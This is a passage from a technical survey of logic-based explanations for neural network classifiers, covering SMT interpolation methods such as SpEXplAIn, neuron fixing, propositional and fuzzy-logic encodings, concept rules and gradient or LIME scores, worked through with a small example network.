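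The same refinement is harmful for explanations. The sample's equations contain only features, all of which also occur in ψ, so the algorithm has nothing to cancel and returns the sample's own bounds. In the running example, these bounds still leave a small box. However, a trained network usually has both positive and negative weights for each feature, so its proof is likely to use both x_i ≥ s_i and x_i ≤ s_i, which shrinks the box to the sample. This is probably why "stronger" relaxed no features in any of the experiments.

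The dual of this algorithm splits ψ's inequalities instead. Negating a conjunction gives a disjunction, so "weaker" can introduce an "or". Take the sample (1, 4, 3), which also belongs to c1, and the case where both neurons are active. The contradiction needs an upper bound on x2, and x2 ≤ 4 is available from the domains as well as from the sample. If the solver takes it from the domains, ψ contributes x2 ≤ 4 and 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0. The "weak" algorithm adds them up before negating and gets 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16. The "weaker" one negates them separately:

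    x2 > 4  ∨  6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0.

No point of the cube satisfies the first part. The second part is the exact rule, so "weaker" does mean covering more here, though the formula also includes a useless alternative.

The choice of algorithm determines how the cases are combined. According to the tutorial by Kolárik and colleagues, McMillan's algorithm, which SpEXplAIn uses, typically joins them with "and", while its dual typically joins them with "or". Since this choice is independent of the arithmetic one, a user can also get conjunctions of disjunctions or disjunctions of conjunctions.

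### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

SpEXplAIn is built on the solver OpenSMT. According to the *SpEXplAIn* page of the University of Lugano (USI), where most of the researchers work, the tool can also call the verifier Marabou to compute interval and abductive explanations. It offers three strategies, which users can chain together.

Generalize computes an interpolant as described above, from a sample or from any existing explanation.

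Reduce makes a conjunction shorter and more general by looking for an unsatisfiable core, a subset of its parts that still contradicts ψ. In the running example, deleting the unneeded inequality 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 from the "strong" formula increases the impact space from 37.9 to 39.0 per cent of the cube. Deleting it from the "weak" formula restores the missing origin and leaves the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2. The faster version of Reduce uses whatever core the solver returns. The full version keeps deleting until every remaining inequality is needed, though a different order of deletion might have led to a shorter formula.

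Capture applies interpolation to a few selected features and keeps the others at the sample's values. It moves the equations for the other features from A to B, computes the interpolant, and adds those equations back at the end. For x1 and x2 in the running example, with x3 fixed at 3, the dual algorithm yields

    6x1 − 4x2 ≥ −15 ∧ x3 = 3,

which is exactly the part of c1's region that lies in that slice. The formula shows how x1 and x2 trade off against each other when x3 is 3. It has nothing to offer for any other value of x3.

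### What the formulas looked like in practice

Labbaf and colleagues tested the strategies on their three classifiers, using 303 samples for heart attack and 50 each for obesity and digits (MNIST). The obesity network takes 15 features and has three hidden layers, of 10, 20 and 10 neurons; the other two networks have one hidden layer each. In the table, "relaxed" is the average share of features that the formula no longer fixes at a single value.

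| Algorithm | Heart: relaxed | Heart: terms | Obesity: relaxed | Obesity: terms | MNIST: relaxed | MNIST: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0% | 20.1 | 0% | 29.0 | 0% | 927.3 |
| strong | 97% | 51.0 | 72% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| mid | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weak | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 46.1 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weaker | 100% | 198.2 | 100% | 64.1 | 100% | 67,330.6 |

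The choice of algorithm hardly affected the running time. Computing one explanation took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for the heart network, 0.30 to 0.42 for obesity and 9 to 11 for MNIST. The "relaxed" column is a crude measure, because a feature counts as relaxed even if its value can change only very slightly.

The small example with x2 > 4 suggests where the seemingly absurd figure of 67,330.6 terms comes from. A background pixel in a digit has the value 0, the lowest the domain allows, so the solver can take the bound x_i ≥ 0 from the domains. The "stronger" formula would then contain two inequalities for every pixel with ink and one for every background pixel. An average of 927.3 terms for 784 pixels means about 143 pixels with ink and 641 without, which is plausible for a handwritten digit.

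If each conflict needs the lower bound for about half of the background pixels, those whose weights have the relevant sign, the "weaker" algorithm attaches about 320 alternatives of the form x_i < 0 to each of the 209 inequalities, for a total of about 67,200 terms. The same calculation gives about 201 terms for the heart network and 69 for obesity, compared with 198.2 and 64.1 in the table.

This explanation is reconstructed from averages, and Labbaf and colleagues do not offer it. If it is right, nearly all the terms in the longest formulas are alternatives that no image can satisfy. Deleting those terms would leave formulas about as short as those from "weak", with impact spaces at least as large.

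### How much Reduce can remove

On the heart network, Reduce had these effects:

| Algorithm | Terms before | Terms, cheap version | Time (s) | Terms, full version | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0.03 | 9.5 | 3.14 |
| strong | 51.0 | 44.6 | 0.83 | 3.8 | 16.77 |
| mid | 51.0 | 39.4 | 0.66 | 4.6 | 11.80 |
| weak | 51.0 | 38.8 | 0.56 | 6.4 | 7.95 |
| weaker | 198.2 | 197.9 | 0.08 | 25.9 | 7.14 |

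The cut from 51.0 terms to 3.8 is the most encouraging result in the paper, since it means that more than nine in ten of the inequalities were superfluous. It is also one of the slowest, taking 16.77 seconds for a formula that took 0.04 seconds to compute. The "strong" formulas shrink the most, probably because their thresholds leave a wide margin and a few of their inequalities are enough. The last row fits the reconstruction above. Reduce can delete only whole parts of a conjunction, not useless alternatives inside a part, so "weaker" remains about four times as long as "weak" both before and after.

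These results did not carry over to the larger networks. The full version timed out on both obesity and MNIST. The version that needs less computation finished on obesity, where it took up to 35 seconds and removed between 0 and about 10% of the terms. On MNIST it timed out for every algorithm except "stronger", where it removed nothing. The limit was two hours for all samples, an average of 144 seconds for each of the 50 MNIST samples, so a longer limit might allow more runs to finish.

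Labbaf and colleagues found that Capture made reduction easier than Generalize did. They compared the two methods on selected pairs of heart features and fixed the other features afterwards. Before any reduction, both methods described the same slices. After full reduction, the formulas from Capture had 9.4 terms on average and took 2.52 seconds, while those from Generalize had 17.4 and took 7.94. Capture's space was larger for 84 per cent of samples when the features were age and blood pressure, and for 89 per cent when they were chest pain and the number of major vessels. In almost all other cases, neither space contained the other. With the version of reduction that needs less computation, Generalize more often gave the larger space.

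### Comparison with fixed values and intervals

On the heart network, the researchers also computed abductive and interval explanations and used them as starting points for two further runs of Generalize. These runs used the "weak" algorithm throughout.

| Explanation | Relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| interval | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
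| Generalize from the sample | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Generalize from the abductive one | 100% | 45.3 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Generalize from the interval one | 100% | 63.5 | 1 | 2.53 |

Computing an interpolant takes a single call and was faster here than either alternative, but the resulting formula is five to six times as long. Full reduction makes it shorter than the abductive explanation but removes the time advantage. The term counts are still not quite comparable, because a term in an interpolant can involve all 13 features, while a term in a box involves one.

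In pairwise checks, the impact spaces of interpolants and boxes consistently overlapped without either containing the other. The box in an interval explanation is extended a long way along one feature before the next, and can include corners that an interpolant misses. An interpolant is guaranteed to improve on a box only if it is computed from that box, because it then contains the box.

The intervals may have been at a disadvantage. The published algorithm for inflated explanations had been implemented only for decision trees, so Labbaf and colleagues wrote their own implementation for networks and strictly limited the number of attempts to widen each interval. A method that optimises the limits, like Onestep, might have produced larger boxes.

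For larger inputs, Labbaf and colleagues compared the running time of Generalize with that of VeriX, which frees pixels one at a time. They rescaled the MNIST images to sizes from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels and used networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. As the number of pixels grew, the time for VeriX rose steeply while the time for Generalize stayed fairly stable, as expected, because VeriX makes one query per pixel and Generalize makes one in total. However, when the number of hidden layers increased from one to four, Generalize slowed down more than VeriX. Labbaf and colleagues suspect that this is because OpenSMT has no optimisations for neural networks, whereas the verifier VeriX uses was made for them.

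### Using the states of the hidden neurons

Kolárik and colleagues address the problem of depth in their 2026 paper on neuron activations. The solver must consider two cases for each hidden ReLU, and a deep network has many combinations of these cases. But running the network on the sample immediately shows which neurons are active there. The researchers use this information in two ways.

Guiding makes the solver try the sample's state first for each neuron, layer by layer. It adds a new variable g that implies that state, and the solver sets g to true whenever it has a free choice. The solver can drop this preference if it leads to a conflict, so the answer stays correct.

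Fixing a neuron is more drastic because it removes the other case from the encoding, which turns the neuron into a linear expression or into 0. An explanation of the simplified network φ′ holds for the original only where the fixed neurons are in the states they were fixed to, so the method adds these states to the explanation as further inequalities. The two networks agree wherever these inequalities hold, so the combined formula is a correct explanation of the original.

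For (1, 1, 3) in the running example, fixing both neurons adds

    2x1 + x3 > 0 ∧ −x1 + x2 − x3 ≤ 0,

and reduces o1 < o2 to 2x1 + x3 < 0. The domains already rule this out, so φ′ can be trivially true and the two added inequalities are the whole explanation. They cover 83.3 per cent of the cube.

A hybrid method falls between these extremes. It uses a standard attack on image classifiers to find a nearby input with a different class, and leaves free any neuron whose state differs between the two inputs, on the assumption that these neurons matter for crossing the decision boundary. For example, the first neuron is active at both (1, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 3), which belongs to c2, while the second is active only at (0, 4, 3), so the hybrid would fix the first and leave the second free.

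### Results on deep networks

The researchers trained networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer on five datasets. The two new datasets were CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, and both have 3,072 input features. The image networks had 1 to 14 layers, and the medical networks had 1 to 8. The researchers explained 100 samples for each network, with a limit of 5 to 15 minutes per explanation depending on the dataset.

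The original method never finished on networks with more than four layers. Guiding all neurons helped a lot, although it still encodes the whole network. Fixing all neurons was the fastest option on the medical data and GTSRB, but it ran into timeouts on deeper networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Kolárik and colleagues attribute these timeouts to a weakness in OpenSMT's simplex procedure. The hybrid was usually the best or second best. VeriX was much slower than these methods on images but slightly faster than all of them on the heart data. Its successor, VeriX+, ran only on the simpler benchmarks with shallow networks, so a comparison with the strongest rival is missing.

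With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods timed out. Fixing all neurons still worked well on GTSRB. VeriX failed on most image networks but did well on the medical ones.

In the tests, fixing neurons made the explanations larger, even though it confines them to inputs with the same activation pattern as the sample. For heart networks with one to four layers and the "strong" algorithm, every explanation computed with guiding alone lay inside the one computed with all neurons fixed. The hybrid explanation contained the guided one in 95 per cent of cases. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region around the sample with fixed neurons is still large and that its simpler, convex constraints are easier to generalise.

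The running example suggests a more specific cause. The "strong" algorithm requires the expressions in its inequalities to be at least as large as they are at the sample (5 and 17 above), while fixing only requires each neuron to have the right sign. The explanation with fixed neurons therefore contains the "strong" interpolant, and covers 83.3 per cent of the cube rather than 37.9 per cent. But it is smaller than the "weak" interpolant, which covers 91.1 per cent. This agrees with the paper's remark that the checks were often inconclusive with weaker algorithms. So the finding that fixing does not reduce generality, or even improves it, is well supported only for the "strong" algorithm.

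Fixing every neuron also makes it unclear what the solver adds. The largest explanation it can produce is one case of the exact formula from the section on decision regions, with one atom per hidden neuron and one per rival class. Substituting the linear expressions layer by layer gives this case directly, without proof search or timeouts, and would make a natural baseline for the method. The hybrid is harder to replace, because its explanations can cover more than one activation pattern.

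Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations remain as complex as those of the 2025 method. Each can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, depending on the network and the input, whereas VeriX explanations take up a few kilobytes. The researchers leave it to other methods to make such long formulas understandable.

The paper also applies fixing to a method other than interpolation, which treats the layers as rounds of a loop and looks for an invariant, a property of the neurons that holds in every layer and guarantees the class at the end. The search fills in templates such as "neuron i is at most …" and checks each candidate. Without fixing, the search mostly timed out even on the medical networks. Fixing let it solve many of those, but it still failed on images.

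### Whether an interpolant gives the reason for a decision

Labbaf and colleagues write that interpolation extracts information which "captures a reason why the given input cannot change classification". Elsewhere they make a stronger promise, to explain the reasons behind the classification, and argue that the relations between features stem from a mathematical proof. But a true statement usually has many proofs, so the relations taken from one proof may give only one of several reasons.

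The sample (1, 1, 3) has at least three. The first is the one worked out above, which goes through the outputs. The second rules out an active second neuron directly, because its sum at the sample is −3. With that neuron inactive, c1 always wins, as shown earlier, so the proof needs nothing else from the sample. The third is like the second but uses x2 ≤ 4 from the domains instead of x2 ≤ 1 from the sample. Each gives its own formulas:

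| Proof | "Strong" interpolant | Share | "Weak" interpolant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| through the outputs | 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 ∧ 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 | 37.9% | 2x1 + x3 > 0 ∧ 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 | 91.1% |
| second neuron, bound from the sample | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 3 | 31.8% | x1 − x2 + x3 ≥ 0 | 83.3% |
| second neuron, bound from the domains | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |

All of these are correct. The first two "strong" formulas are incomparable, since (4, 1.5, 0) satisfies only the first and (0, 0, 3) only the second. The third proof yields the prism from the beginning of this report, and its formula does not contain x2. If x2 were a patient's blood pressure, a doctor would conclude from the first formula that blood pressure played a part in the decision, and from the third that it did not. Abductive explanations similarly depend on the order of the features, but here the order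 is hidden in the solver's search, where users are less likely to notice it.

The 2026 experiments give some idea of how much this matters in practice. Guiding changes the order in which the solver tries the cases and so could lead it to other proofs, but 98 per cent of the "strong" explanations for the heart networks were equivalent with and without guiding. This suggests that small changes to one solver have little effect on the explanations. The result does not cover other solvers or encodings, and fixing neurons did change the explanations.

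The algorithm is a second source of variation because it produces up to five formulas from one proof. On the running example, "strong", "mid" and "weak" have the same coefficients and differ only in their thresholds. The coefficients come from the network's weights, so the network determines the trade-off they express, in which a rise of 4 in x1 offsets a rise of 6 in x2. The threshold of 17 comes from the sample, and 8.5 reflects only the choice of f = 0.5.

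Blicha and colleagues assume that one problem has several interpolants and that not all of them are useful, and model checkers run several algorithms in the hope that one will produce a useful interpolant. Labbaf and colleagues likewise advise users to try several and choose what suits the application. In verification, the choice doesn't matter as long as the interpolant completes the proof, but in an explanation it affects which features a reader believes to be important. An interpolant is therefore "a reason" rather than "the reason", unless it is a classification rule, because all classification rules for the same class describe the same set of inputs, even if they look different.

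## Other logical languages for explaining networks

Some researchers build formulas from atoms other than linear inequalities, or keep the inputs but change what the connectives mean. Either choice affects what a formula can guarantee.

| Language | Example of an atom | How the formula relates to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear real arithmetic | 2x1 + x3 ≥ 5 | proved for every input |
| Propositional logic | blood type = A | proved for every combination of discrete values |
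| Łukasiewicz logic | x1, with a truth value from 0 to 1 | equal to the (rescaled) output by construction |
| Rules over concepts | the bird has a hooked bill | agreement measured on test data |
| Formulas over hidden neurons | neuron 7 outputs at least 0.3 | probability estimated from samples |

### Propositional formulas over discrete features

If every feature has finitely many values, an atom can simply state which value a feature has. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, describes a classifier by one "class formula" for each class, which is a classification rule in the terms used here. His example is a classifier for a disease, and its formula for the class "yes" is

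    diabetes ∧ (  overweight
                ∨ (normal weight ∧ blood type A or B)
                ∨ (underweight ∧ blood type A, B or AB) ).

A patient called Lara has diabetes, is overweight and has blood type A, so her class is "yes". The class formula explains this correctly, but Darwiche considers it a trivial answer because it would be the same for every patient in the class. He wants a reason built from Lara's own characteristics. The *complete reason* is the weakest formula that guarantees the class and uses only her characteristics, joined by "and" and "or". For Lara it is

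    diabetes ∧ (overweight ∨ blood type A).

An implicant of a formula is a conjunction of atoms that implies it, and a prime implicant is one that no longer implies the formula if we weaken it in any way. The prime implicants of the complete reason are called *sufficient reasons*, and they are the same as the minimal abductive explanations. Lara has two, "diabetes and overweight" and "diabetes and blood type A".

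The complete reason contains all the sufficient reasons, so it doesn't depend on the order in which an algorithm frees the features. In the running example, fixing any two features of the sample (1, 1, 3) guarantees c1, so the complete reason would be "at least two of x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3".

The complete reason also shows how to change a decision. Written as a conjunction, it requires that Lara have diabetes and that she be overweight or have blood type A. Darwiche calls each of these requirements a necessary reason. Changing the decision requires violating at least one of them, though a violation is not always enough. Lara's class would change if she were underweight with blood type O, but not if she were underweight with type AB.

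Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, compute complete reasons with a new kind of universal quantifier, which applies to a single value of a variable. The computation turns a quantified formula into a quantifier-free one, as the elimination of hidden neurons did earlier. It takes linear time if the class formula is an "and" of "ors".

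### Compiling a network into a circuit

For a neural network, the class formula first has to be produced. Darwiche describes a method for networks with binary inputs and step neurons, which output only 0 or 1, so each neuron computes a Boolean function of its inputs. The method converts each neuron into a small decision graph and connects these graphs into a circuit for the whole network. If the weights are whole numbers, converting a neuron takes time proportional to its number of inputs times the sum of the absolute values of its weights and threshold. Real weights first have to be scaled and truncated to whole numbers, so the circuit describes a slightly altered network.

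Compiling a network into a circuit is worthwhile when we have many questions about it. An SMT solver starts a new search for each query, whereas a circuit of a suitable form yields the complete reason for any instance in time linear in the circuit's size. Researchers have compiled networks with hundreds of inputs. One of these networks distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. For one picture of a 0, three white pixels out of 256 are a sufficient reason. The network therefore assigns 0 to all 2^253 images in which those three pixels are white, and nearly all of these images look like noise. The explanation is short and proved, but it is more useful for finding the network's weaknesses than for learning what a zero looks like.

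### What is lost by discretising

Propositional logic can handle continuous features only after they are divided into intervals. This is harmless for a decision tree, which compares each feature with only a few thresholds. Darwiche gives the example of a tree that classifies people by age and body mass index (BMI). The class is "yes" for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, for those aged 18 to 39 with at least 27, and for those aged 40 or more with at least 25. Dividing age at 18 and 40, and BMI at 25, 27 and 30, preserves every decision.

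It can still make the reasons less informative. For a person aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the complete reason is "at least 40, with a BMI from 27 to 30", which merely repeats the person's intervals. Darwiche's more recent *general reason* may also use sets of intervals that include the person's own:

    (age ≥ 18 ∧ BMI ≥ 27)  ∨  (age ≥ 40 ∧ BMI ≥ 25).

A ReLU network with a slanted decision boundary loses more. Suppose we cut each feature of the running example at 2 and write p1 for x1 ≥ 2, p2 for x2 ≥ 2 and p3 for x3 ≥ 2. This divides the cube into eight cells. Using the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, we find that four cells belong entirely to c1 and the other four contain points of both classes. The four pure cells are those where at least two of p1, ¬p2 and p3 hold. The weakest propositional formula that guarantees c1 is therefore

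    (p1 ∧ ¬p2) ∨ (p1 ∧ p3) ∨ (¬p2 ∧ p3),

and it covers half of the cube, although the region of c1 fills 91.1 per cent.

The sample (1, 1, 3) now has only one sufficient reason, x2 < 2 ∧ x3 ≥ 2. It loses the other two because x1 = 1 has been weakened to x1 < 2, which together with x3 ≥ 2 doesn't guarantee the sample's class. For example, the point (0, 4, 2) satisfies both conditions but belongs to c2.

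We could instead assign each mixed cell to the class that fills most of it. The resulting formula for c1, p1 ∨ ¬p2 ∨ p3, agrees with the network on 93.0 per cent of the cube, hardly better than assigning c1 everywhere. Moving the thresholds for x1 and x3 from 2 to 1.5 raises this to 95.5 per cent. Finer intervals would improve agreement further, but four intervals for each of 13 features already make 67 million cells, and some cells along a slanted boundary always remain mixed.

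### Short formulas fitted to data

Despite these losses, short propositional formulas can classify real data surprisingly well. In *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2023) split every numerical feature at its median. For each formula length, counted as the total number of atoms and connectives, they searched for the formula with the fewest errors on half of the data. They used the other half to see where longer formulas stopped helping. The last column below gives the lowest error they quote from other papers.

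| Dataset | Length | Test error | Lowest error quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 6 | 27% | 24% (neural network) |
| Breast cancer | 8 | 4.7% | 2.6% (naive Bayes) |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 7 | 14% | 4% (neural network) |

Under the credit formula, managers always get a loan, and other applicants get one unless they have a negative balance and want a long loan. Jaakkola and colleagues attribute the larger error on the radar data to crudely splitting its real-valued readings at the median.

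The same group therefore let the search choose the thresholds in *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2024). On seven datasets, the resulting formulas came within 1 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of random forests and XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. With one threshold per feature, the formulas had average lengths between 2.8 and 6.9. On data about student dropout, the search set the threshold for course units passed at 2 instead of the median, 5, and accuracy improved considerably. On several other datasets the median did as well or slightly better, probably because flexible thresholds make overfitting easier. In the worst cases the search took days on a computing cluster, whereas the tree methods took less than five minutes on a laptop.

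These formulas describe the data, and a network trained on the same data may behave differently. If a formula and a network are each 90 per cent accurate on a two-class problem, they can disagree on 20 per cent of the cases. Both papers mention that one could fit a formula to a classifier's outputs instead. Using the outputs for a sample of inputs gives only statistical agreement. The formula can be exact if it is fitted to the outputs for every possible combination of input values, but the 2023 paper warns that it will generally be very long.

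In an earlier paper, *Explainability via Short Formulas*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2022) require an explanation to guarantee the class. They look for the shortest formula that holds for a given instance and implies the class formula, which makes it an interpolant between the two. Deciding whether an interpolant of a given length exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is probably harder than any problem in NP.

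They also prove that some shortest formula is always a list of the instance's own feature values. Suppose that a formula guarantees the class, holds for the instance and mentions only two features. Fixing those two features at the instance's values makes the formula true whatever the other features are, so the two values already guarantee the class. Allowing arbitrary formulas therefore does not shorten the explanation of a single decision in propositional logic, but it can in linear arithmetic, where a single atom such as x1 + x3 ≥ 4 can replace equations for several features.

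### Łukasiewicz logic

Another way to handle continuous features is to treat their values as degrees of truth. In Łukasiewicz logic, a fuzzy logic, every formula has a truth value between 0 and 1. If formulas A and B have values a and b, then "not A" has the value 1 − a, and "if A then B" has the value min{1, 1 − a + b}. The implication is therefore fully true when b is at least a, and its value decreases as b falls further below a.

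ReLU is already present in these two connectives. The formula ¬(a → b) has the value

    1 − min{1, 1 − a + b} = max{0, a − b} = ReLU(a − b).

To apply this to the running example, we divide each feature by 4 and write u1, u2 and u3 for the results, which lie between 0 and 1. The output of the second hidden neuron, also divided by 4, is max{0, u2 − u1 − u3}. The formula

    ¬(¬(u2 → u1) → u3)

has exactly this value. The first neuron needs division by whole numbers, which plain Łukasiewicz logic lacks, and the truncated sum a ⊕ b = min{1, a + b}, which is shorthand for ¬a → b. Its output divided by 16 is u1/4 ⊕ u1/4 ⊕ u3/4. Class c1 wins when h1 ≥ 4h2, which is the same as h1/16 ≥ h2/4, so the whole network becomes one implication:

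    ¬(¬(u2 → u1) → u3)  →  (u1/4 ⊕ u1/4 ⊕ u3/4).

The value of this formula is min{1, 1 + o1/16}. It is 1 exactly in the decision region of c1, and outside that region it varies linearly with o1. For example, the value is 15/16 at (0, 4, 3), where o1 = −1, and 0 at (0, 4, 0).

The method works for every ReLU network with rational weights and bounded inputs. For each neuron, we add up the positive and negative terms separately, scale both sums to lie between 0 and 1, and combine them by ¬(a → b). Conversely, a ReLU network can compute any such formula, since a → b has the value min{1, 1 − a + b} = 1 − ReLU(a − b), so the networks and the formulas are equally expressive. In 1951, Robert McNaughton showed that the formulas without division define exactly the continuous piecewise linear functions from [0, 1]^n to [0, 1] whose pieces have whole-number coefficients.

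This translation needs no separate case for each activation pattern, because the connectives contain the case distinction. But like a formula that uses ReLU as a symbol, it only restates the network. It can also be much longer than the network, because if a neuron feeds 50 neurons in the next layer, we have to write out its formula 50 times unless we give it a name. The truth values are also easy to misread. The network assigns the point with value 15/16 to c2, although that value looks like near certainty that the class is c1.

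### Rules over named concepts

The languages so far describe inputs in terms of the features that the network receives. Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues wanted atoms that people would use themselves, such as "has a hooked bill". Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, train networks whose inputs are the activations of named concepts, each between 0 and 1. The concepts may come directly from the data or from another network, for example an image classifier that estimates 108 visible attributes of a bird. A typical rule, from data on patients in intensive care, is

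    for all c:  death(c) ↔ stroke(c) ∧ high age(c) ∧ ¬atrial fibrillation(c).

A doctor can read this and question the third condition. Ciravegna and colleagues call their rules first-order logic because of the "for all". But the part after it has no quantifiers, and c is the only variable, so it works like a propositional formula. The quantifier is outside the formula, as it is in the guarantee of a space explanation.

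Ciravegna and colleagues' method removes most concepts during training, using a penalty on large weights and a pruning step. It then runs the network on the data, rounds every concept and output to 0 or 1, and records the results in a truth table. Each row with output 1 becomes a conjunction, and the rule joins these conjunctions with "or". The data support the rule only for the combinations of concepts that occurred, and Ciravegna and colleagues state that they assume it carries over to the rest of the concept space.

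Rounding can introduce errors even for combinations that did occur. Activations of 0.6 and 0.6 round to the same row of the table as 0.95 and 0.95, but the network may assign them to different classes. The researchers therefore measure *fidelity*, the share of test cases where the rule and the network agree. These are the results for the variant that they consider the best compromise, which prunes whole concepts from the input layer:

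| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Terms in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 15.8 |
| Electoral democracy | 90.4% | 88.2% | 94.7% | 9.1 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 80.5 |
| Bird species | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 14.7 |

The rule's answer differs from the network's for more than one patient in nine. The examples in the paper are a selection of the best rules and are much shorter than average. The intensive-care rule above has three atoms, while the average is 15.8.

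A rule's high fidelity does not show that it holds outside the data. For even digits, the variant in the table gave the rule "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9". Another variant, a ReLU network, gave a long rule that lists the five even digits and, for each, requires all nine other digits to be absent. Both rules had a fidelity of about 99.8 per cent, and they agree on every image in which the classifier recognises exactly one digit. On an image in which it recognises none, the short rule gives "even" and the long one does not. Read literally, the "for all" in each rule covers such images, but the test data contains few or none with which to check whether either rule is right for its network.

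Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues later developed a variant called entropy-based networks. For each class, the network learns a weight for each concept, and training penalises the entropy of these weights. Entropy is low when a few concepts carry nearly all the weight, so the penalty favours short rules. The rules still come from a truth table, so they have the same kind of support as those from the earlier method.

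All of these methods need a list of named concepts before training. NeuroLogic (2025) instead starts with an ordinary trained network and turns the activations at a chosen layer into predicates. It builds rules from these predicates, then uses human knowledge to connect them to recognisable properties of the input. It has been applied to a Transformer that judges the sentiment of texts, where a formula over raw inputs would be impractically long.

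### Formulas over hidden neurons

Space explanations must not include hidden neurons, but formulas that include them can be much simpler. In the running example, h2 = 0 guarantees c1. A short formula over the inputs can express the same condition, but for a neuron deep in a large network, such a formula may be enormous.

Kenneth McMillan, who devised the interpolation algorithm that SpEXplAIn uses, explored this idea in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020). His interpolants are conditions on the activations of a hidden layer. Unlike an ordinary interpolant, which must imply the conclusion, a Bayesian interpolant only has to make it very probable, with the probability estimated from data.

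In the running example, relaxing h2 = 0 to h2 ≤ 0.5 increases the condition's coverage of the cube from 83.3 to 88.8 per cent. The condition no longer guarantees c1, since (0, 0.5, 0) satisfies it and belongs to c2. But if inputs are spread evenly over the cube, the network assigns c1 to 99.7 per cent of those that satisfy the condition, which would be good enough for many purposes.

However, the figure depends on how the inputs are distributed. If x1 and x3 were always 0 and x2 ranged from just above 0 to 0.5, every input would satisfy the condition and belong to c2. A proved formula does not depend on the distribution, because it holds for each input separately.

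### Raw inputs or concepts

For tabular data, formulas can often use atoms that are both readable and suitable for proof. Age and cholesterol are raw inputs of the heart-attack network and also concepts that a doctor uses, so a formula about them can be proved and, if it is short enough, understood. For images, a solver can handle a precise atom such as "Pixel 412 has a brightness of at least 0.3", but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader.

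People can read concepts, but someone must first link them to pixels. In the bird example, an image network estimates the attributes and a second network derives the species from them. If the second network uses only ReLU, a solver could prove rules about it, because its inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and "the activation for hooked bill is at least 0.5" is a linear atom. Ciravegna and colleagues instead measure fidelity, which gives a weaker guarantee for this step than a proof would.

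Nobody can write down a formula for hooked bills in terms of pixels, so for the step from pixels to attributes the researchers trained a network, which they can only test against labelled pictures. If this network is also piecewise linear, some linear formula over the pixels is true exactly when its "hooked bill" output reaches 0.5. But even a proof of that formula would concern only the output, and the bird in the picture might still have a straight bill.

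The labels are imperfect too. Because the original annotations were noisy, Ciravegna and colleagues assigned an attribute to a whole species if at least half of the species' pictures showed it, so a picture can be labelled "hooked bill" even if the bill is out of sight. Small error rates also add up across the atoms of a rule. Their rule for the black-footed albatross has ten atoms. If the image network were right about each atom 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would be right about all ten in about 60 per cent of pictures.

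## Feature scores, sampled rules and decision trees

Most people who want to explain a network's output use methods that involve no proof. These methods give each feature a score, find a rule that usually holds, or imitate the network with a simpler model. They work on networks far too large for a solver, but it is often unclear what their results imply about untested inputs.

### Gradients

The gradient of an output lists how fast the output changes as each feature increases while the others stay the same. For an image classifier, the gradient has one entry per pixel, and a saliency map shows the size of each entry as the brightness of that pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

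In the running example, we take the gradient of o1 − o2 = 2h1 − 8h2. The second hidden neuron is inactive at (1, 1, 3), so near this sample the difference is 4x1 + 2x3 and its gradient is (4, 0, 2). The zero for x2 is correct, because a small change in x2 doesn't change either output. Yet x2 has the coefficient −4 in the exact rule 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 4x2, because the second neuron is active everywhere on the decision boundary except at the origin, and where it is active the gradient is (12, −8, 10).

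A ReLU network's gradient stays the same as long as the activation pattern does, so we can work out how far it remains valid. The second neuron's sum is −3 at the sample, and it rises by at most 3 if no feature changes by more than 1. The gradient is exact within that distance, but the nearest point of the decision boundary is 11/9 away. The gradient therefore gives the correct effect of a small change, but finding what would change the class requires information from further away. In this network x2 scores zero over 83.3 per cent of the cube.

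### Simpler models fitted to the network

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) computes scores from a wider neighbourhood of the sample. It generates random variations of the sample, runs the network on each, gives more weight to the closer ones and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the scores. LIME needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

The scores depend on how wide the neighbourhood is. If we fit a linear model to o1 − o2 using only points within distance 1 of (1, 1, 3), we get the gradient back. If we spread the points evenly over the cube and weight them equally, the best fit is about

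    5.2x1 − 1.2x2 + 3.2x3 − 3.7.

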